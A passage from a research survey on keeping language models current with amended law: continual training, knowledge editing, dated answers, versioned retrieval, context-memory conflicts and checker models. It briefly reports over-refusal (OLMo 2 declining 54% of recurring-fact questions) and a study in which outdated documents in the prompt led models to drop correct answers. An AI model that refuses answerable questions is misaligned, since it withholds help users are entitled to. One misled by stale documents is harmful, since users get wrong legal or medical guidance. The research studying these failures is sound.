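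The best combination had lower general ability than a single model of the same design trained on all the text, averaging 49.6% against 52.5% on eight standard tests. Each component learns from only part of the corpus, and the most recent one had less than a tenth of it. Faro and colleagues also sorted documents by crawl date, so the recent components still include old pages.

#### Components for legal text

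In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) applied continued training to law, training classifiers on one period after another rather than on shuffled text from all periods. The classifiers assigned topics to British and European legislation and identified the human rights at issue in European court cases. On later documents, chronological training did better than shuffled training in three of six datasets and worse in the other three, apparently because the classifiers relied too much on recent text. Methods that limit forgetting, including replay and small added components, improved the results in most cases.

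Discarding old law can make a model perform worse, as a comparison within the study shows. The researchers trained on the older half of the documents, the newer half, or both, and the F1 scores for the more detailed EU topics were 59.3, 64.6 and 66.8 respectively. Recent text helped more, but adding the old text still raised the score. However, classification is easier than answering a legal question, and a model can assign a statute to the topic of housing without knowing which version is in force.

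In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) froze the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that generates text, and trained a small added component, called an adapter, on European judgments in chronological order. Whenever the loss rose unusually far above its recent average, the software froze the current adapter and started another. For each new text, it merged the adapters, weighting each by how closely its training text resembled the new one.

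On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, freezing the original model and training several adapters gave a perplexity of 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary continued training and 2.45 for the best form of replay. This method updated 0.8% as many weights as replay and did not need to store old documents. A single adapter reached 2.53, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from freezing the original model rather than from using several adapters.

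Santosh and Vuong argue that replay can also revive superseded precedents, and give two examples. In one, the models wrote reasoning for a case about the legal recognition of a transgender man. LexTempus cited *Christine Goodwin v. UK* (2002), in which the court abandoned its earlier position. The replay model cited *Cossey v. UK* (1990), which represented that earlier position. Two chosen examples cannot show how often this error happens. In the paper's larger test, however, on 750 judgments from after the training period, the replay model's paragraphs agreed better with the facts of the real ones (69.5 against 65.3 on an automatic measure).

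A small amendment would probably not trigger a new adapter, because replacing "schriftlich" with "in Textform" in one sentence hardly affects the loss on a whole document. The software also chooses adapters by similarity of text, and a tenant's question from 2025 looks much like one from 2024. Prior and colleagues raise the more basic objection that both ChronosLex and LexTempus adapt only once the new law has appeared in the training text, so until then the current rule is absent for them too.

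### Writing single facts into the weights

When an amendment takes effect, a developer could in theory train the model on that change alone. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many such corrections follow one another. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on a sequence of twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. For each fact, they either repeated the same statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences.

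The researchers then asked new questions about the facts. A strict score required the model to use the fact correctly, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated it. After training on one repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the model could often recite a fact that it could not apply. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. A model trained only on the sentence "the tenant must declare the objection in text form" might repeat it on request and still tell a tenant that an emailed objection is invalid.

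After all twenty facts, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. A replication with different invented facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%. To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and varied the method for each part:

| Method for the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten facts with repeated statements | Accuracy on it after ten facts with varied examples |
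|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The model retained the first fact better when the researchers taught later facts with varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made almost no difference. A developer could therefore add an amendment carefully and still lose it by adding later facts carelessly. The reason is not settled, because training on a repeated sentence also changed the weights more, and larger changes are known to cause more forgetting.

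After training with repeated statements, a typical fact that the model could no longer use at all still kept 69% of the gain in log probability that training had produced. In about two thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. The lost facts resemble dispreferred facts, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that a better prompt could recover them.

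Training the model on corrections also damaged its other abilities. After it was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in applying new facts supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Legislation can change many more than twenty facts at once, and the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act alone amended dozens of statutes. The invented facts were harder to learn than ordinary news because most of them contradicted what the model already knew, but an amended rule does too.

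### Editing a fact and the rules that depend on it

Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise than training on examples until the answer changes. It calculates a small change to selected weights that replaces one answer with another. It targets known errors, whether they arose because older text outweighed the current rule or because the rule was absent from the corpus, so someone has to supply a list of rules that have changed.

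Such an edit may only cover up the old fact. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which Holmov and colleagues undid more than 70% of edits made with two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, by switching off less than 10% of the edited weights. Covering up the old fact would be enough for a tenant if the model reliably gave the current answer. But O'Neill and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts just by rephrasing the question, so an edit that works for one wording may fail for another.

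The harder problem in law is deciding which other statements an edit should change. When the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a model that learned the new date also had to change its answer about how long a company has left to prepare, while keeping 2 August 2026 as the start of the transparency rules. An edit can therefore fail by leaving linked statements unchanged or by changing similar statements that are still correct.

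O'Neill and colleagues included such linked questions, for example whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid when filled with liquid nitrogen. Their results suggest that a model can apply a new fact to its consequences if training presents the fact in enough ways. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though none of the prompts spelled out a consequence. Because the study used further training, it does not show that directly editing selected weights would have the same effect.

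Santosh and Vuong doubt that editing suits law at all, because courts often reinterpret a rule gradually, leaving no single sentence to replace. This objection is convincing for case law but much weaker for a changed deadline or form requirement. Even in those cases, a model edited to replace the old rule would give wrong answers about events before the change. The edit would have to store both versions of the rule and the date of the change.

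### Rewarding dated answers

Post-training can change how a model presents what it knows. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers from a target year can bring out newer facts. Developers can also reward answers that state the date of their information, which is one of the few changes to training that help when the model lacks the newer fact. For example, "Under the law as of mid-2024, the objection had to be in writing; this may have changed" is true even if the model never learned about the amendment.

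The reward has to discourage a model from adding the warning to every answer, because readers then couldn't tell which rules to check. Suppose a correct answer without a warning scores 1 point, a wrong answer without one loses 4, and any answer with a warning scores 0.5. If p is the probability that the rule still stands, an answer without a warning scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.5 only if p is above 0.9. For a type of rule with a 5% chance of amendment each year, the model should start adding the warning about two years after its knowledge ends.

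To follow such a policy, the model needs the current date and a reasonable idea of how often a rule changes. The year-prefixed T5 model had some idea of how often facts change, since its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. But when a requirement has stood unchanged for many years, like a handwritten signature, the model has no past changes from which to learn that parliament might drop it. The graders also need an up-to-date list of amendments, or they will reward confident but outdated answers.

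Post-training already makes some models more cautious. The OLMo 2 assistant, for example, declined to answer 54% of questions about recurring facts. Declining avoids a false statement but also withholds the older rule, which a tenant with an older dispute may need. Rewards can also shape what a model does before it answers. Fan and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to make legal search agents, which look up sources on their own, search for the law that applied at the time of a case. They observed that these agents rarely include the date of the case in their queries.

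## What supplying the current text at answer time can correct

A model doesn't need to have learned an amendment if the prompt contains the amended text. Retrieving the current text can therefore correct an outdated answer whether the current rule was absent from the training data, outweighed by older text or disfavored. But retrieval adds steps, and a mistake at any of them can cause the model to give the old rule again.

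Suppose the tenant from the German benchmark, who received notice and objected by email in February 2025, asks an assistant in October 2026 whether the objection is valid. To answer correctly, the system has to recognise that the law may have changed, determine which date's law applies, search a collection of legal texts, choose the version in force on that date, read it and write the answer.

### Deciding to search and fixing the date

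Many assistants let the model decide whether to search. A model that learned the writing requirement from hundreds of handbooks may be confident enough to answer without searching. A developer can prevent this by making the system search for every legal question, though this adds some delay even when the rule hasn't changed.

The system then needs the as-of date, which is usually the date of the events, so someone has to work out which events matter. The three dates in the tenant's question (the notice, the objection and the question itself) all fall after the amendment, so confusing them would do no harm. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January 2025, software that used the first date in the question would retrieve the old rule.

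### Searching and ranking

Most retrieval systems search by similarity. They convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They then return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This search may well find section 574b, but it can hardly distinguish the old version from the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy in which a period changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the period is almost equally similar to both versions.

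Some systems have a language model reorder search results by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models promote passages merely because they look new. Seven models ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries, then ranked them again after each passage was given an invented publication date, from 1926 for the top one to 2025 for the bottom one. The top ten passages in the second ranking were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than those in the first, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

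The average effect is much smaller than that jump suggests. If the models had ranked by date alone, the top ten would have become 90 years newer. The top passages also had the oldest dates by design, so any instability in the ranking would make the top ten newer, even without a preference for recent text. In a second, more direct test, four of the models chose between two equally relevant passages, then chose again after the researchers had dated the preferred one 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to a quarter of the choices on average. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected.

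A page's date doesn't reliably show when someone last checked its content, so preferring newer pages may not help the tenant. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor, and that even correcting a typo can reset the date. A page dated 2026 may therefore still state that an email is not enough. If the tenant had objected in 2024, favoring newer text would be a mistake even if every date were accurate.

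### Collections that contain only current law

If a developer removed all superseded versions from the collection, the tenant who objected in February 2025 would get the right text, but a tenant who objected in 2024 would not.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested this on French tax law. They collected 32,436 versions of provisions, with start dates from 1938 onwards. Articles in the main tax code had 5.7 versions on average, and one on tax-exempt income had 94. Eleven models then answered 209 questions about rates, thresholds and other figures that applied on a particular date. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right figure:

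| What the model received | Correct answers, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The current version of the right article | 2.7% |
| Articles found by search, in the version for the date in question | 98.3% |
| The right article, in the version for the date in question | 99.1% |

The first two figures are low largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped every question that any model had answered correctly without documents in four attempts, and kept only one question whose answer still appeared in the current text. The figures therefore don't measure how often a collection of only current texts misleads people in practice, but they illustrate that even a very capable model can't find a number in a text that no longer includes it.

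The 98.3% result is more informative because the system had to find both the article and the version. It searched for the five most relevant articles, then looked up the version of each that applied on the date in the question, so the search never had to distinguish two versions of the same article. The task was still easier than much legal work, because every question asked for a single figure and about 84% named the article. The German cases required more legal reasoning, and even with date-filtered retrieval, only about half of the answers got full marks for that reasoning.

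### The version data a legal database needs

To look up a version by date, software needs a separate entry for each version of each provision, with the date it came into force, the date it ended and a link to its replacement. A version was in force on date t if:

start date ≤ t ≤ end date

For section 574b(1), the entry with "in writing" would end on 31 December 2024 and link to the entry with "in text form", which would start on 1 January 2025 and have no end date yet. Légifrance, the official French database from which Cymbler and colleagues took their texts, provides start and end dates and a status, such as repealed or not yet in force. Fan and colleagues also marked each provision in their Chinese test with the dates it was in force.

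The start date matters because the newest version may not be in force yet. In November 2024, tenants using a system that always took the latest published text would have read that an email was enough before the rule allowing it took effect. The French collection includes versions that will not take effect until 2031.

The entries should cover single provisions rather than whole statutes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that full versions of a statute from different dates are nearly identical, so a similarity search still has trouble telling them apart. It also proposes that if no version was in force on the requested date, a system should report that instead of returning the current one.

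*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes lookup functions that always return the same versions for the same provision, date and database state. If the model supplies no date, the functions use the current time. This is convenient for most questions, but a model that omits the date of the events will get today's law without warning.

The lookup can also return more than one version. For a question about the form of a long commercial lease in 2025, software given only the date has to return both the old and the new requirement, and someone must then check when the lease began. The functions in *Deterministic Legal Agents* leave the choice between versions to a later step.

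A provision can also be in force before its duties apply, as with the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems. The paper therefore provides a separate lookup for when a version applies. Users can also check what the database would have shown on an earlier day, which would help a lawyer find out whether an assistant's answer was already wrong when given or became outdated later.

Someone has to write out the amended text for each database entry, because an amending act often contains only editing instructions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites 2025 work by Prior and colleagues in which language models applied such instructions to statutes. The models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A database built this way could therefore contain incorrect text even where its dates are correct.

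### When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned

Once the system has found the right version, the prompt contains "text form", but the model may have learned "in writing". *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) examined this kind of conflict in 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Each prompt made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the fact, in this case the capital of Poland. The researchers recorded whether the model gave the answer it had learned or the one in the prompt. They used about 47,000 pairings of a country with a false capital, as well as five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book.

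Averaged over all models and kinds of fact, the models gave the learned answer instead of the one in the prompt 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of learned answers. This is partly because small models had learned less. Several could not name the author of a single book even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no learned answer to give.

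The researchers also expected models to keep to the learned answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. They found this pattern in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. That model's training text may have been so extensive that it learned even rarely mentioned capitals well. The researchers also measured frequency indirectly, by how common a country's name is in general text rather than how often the model's corpus stated its capital. If the pattern holds for law, a model is most likely to disregard a supplied amendment when the old rule is widely known.

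The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the prompt more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. This is a reason to supply the full amended section rather than the gazette's one-line instruction. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of learned answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3.

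Fouilhé and colleagues did not test facts that change over time. An amended statute is plausible, unlike the claim that London is the capital of Poland, which a model would be right to reject. They also had the models continue plain text, which is not how people use an assistant.

#### Results for current models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. When a prompt told a model its previous answer and then presented a document that contradicted it, the three models followed the document 94% to 98% of the time. When the conflict spanned several turns of a conversation, the rates were 84% for GPT-5.5, 85% for Claude and 96% for Gemini. But when the prompt framed the question as one about the model's own knowledge, Gemini followed the document only 12% of the time.

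Models now seem to ignore supplied documents less often. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites an older result by Wu and colleagues, in which models followed contradicting text about 60% of the time. The tests used different questions and documents, so the difference is not a measured improvement. But the French results are consistent with improvement, since each of the eleven models answered at least 95% of the questions correctly when given the versioned collection.

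Models can still answer incorrectly when given the correct document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models on documents that change over time. When the models had documents, 4% to 5% of their wrong answers contradicted the source on a date or replaced a value in it with one from memory. In 5.5% of all items, a model that had been right without documents became wrong after receiving the correct one.

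Users may not learn that there was a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Gemini and two open models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. The tenant would benefit from knowing that the rule changed in 2025, because the landlord may be relying on the old version.

### When the supplied text is outdated

A model that readily follows documents will also follow outdated ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each model without any documents. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with a short outdated document in the prompt. The table shows how often the model then stopped giving the current answer:

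| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Even a strong model can make this error: GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Its figures for the other subjects are based on only 15 to 46 answers each.

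The prompts for the four open models called the outdated document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. A model that followed the prompt would give the outdated answer, so the high figures partly measure instruction-following. A fairer test labeled the document only with its year and gave no such instruction. On legal questions in that test, Qwen2.5-7B still no longer gave 44% of its originally correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B no longer gave 17%.

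#### Stating an expiry date

Next, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes with a known date and showed a model the same old document twice. The first prompt set the question at a time when the guidance still applied, and the second at a time after its replacement. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer first and the current one second. In some prompts, the researchers also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The figures below are the share of old answers while the guidance applied minus the share after its replacement, so a perfect model would score 100 points:

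| Model | Dates only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When given the expiry date, the two larger models almost always chose correctly between two given answers. This makes sense because the dates of a document and a question don't show whether the rule changed in between. An expiry date lets the model compare two dates instead of having to recall the change, although the smaller models often failed even at that. The researchers did not run this test on the newest systems. Still, the result is a good reason to include a version's end date in the prompt with the text, and not just use it to filter the search results.

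Publication dates were much less useful. In another test, the researchers ranked one current and two outdated documents partly by how recent they were. With accurate dates, the ranking reduced wrong answers in law from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. With incorrect dates, it never put the current document first.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated may not help. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated recommendations, it no longer correctly answered 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly.

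### Checking the answer with a second model

A developer can have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. Shah and colleagues tested whether such checkers detect when an answer cites a replaced document. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards, because the publisher's index records which RFC replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old RFC after it had been replaced. They gave the checker the titles, dates and summaries of both RFCs, but removed any sentence in the summaries that mentioned the replacement.

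In some tests the checker also received an entry from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the four models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. This says little about the models, since simple software that looks up the RFC in the same record would catch all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each model caught:

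| Checker | Texts without a record | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing the entry from "in force" to the true statement that no replacement was recorded made little difference. With the new wording, Gemini caught 6 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10. With a second random set of deletions, all four models again caught fewer errors with the record than without it.

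With the warning, three of the models regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 correct answers citing RFCs that a later RFC had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these RFCs replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the incomplete record, and 8 again when it had the record and the warning. The models therefore seem to have relied on either the record or the texts, rather than weighing one against the other.

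A sensible approach might be to look up every citation in the record with ordinary software, then have a model compare the texts without seeing the record. A person would still have to review the false alarms.

The results may not carry over to statutes. The models were better at recognising a replacement when both RFCs had nearly the same title. Among the 15 pairs with different titles, Claude caught 7 errors and Gemma caught 2. The test also covered only documents that another document had replaced entirely. For an amendment within a section, such as the one to section 574b(1), a checker would have to compare the answer's wording with the version in force on the date of the tenant's email.
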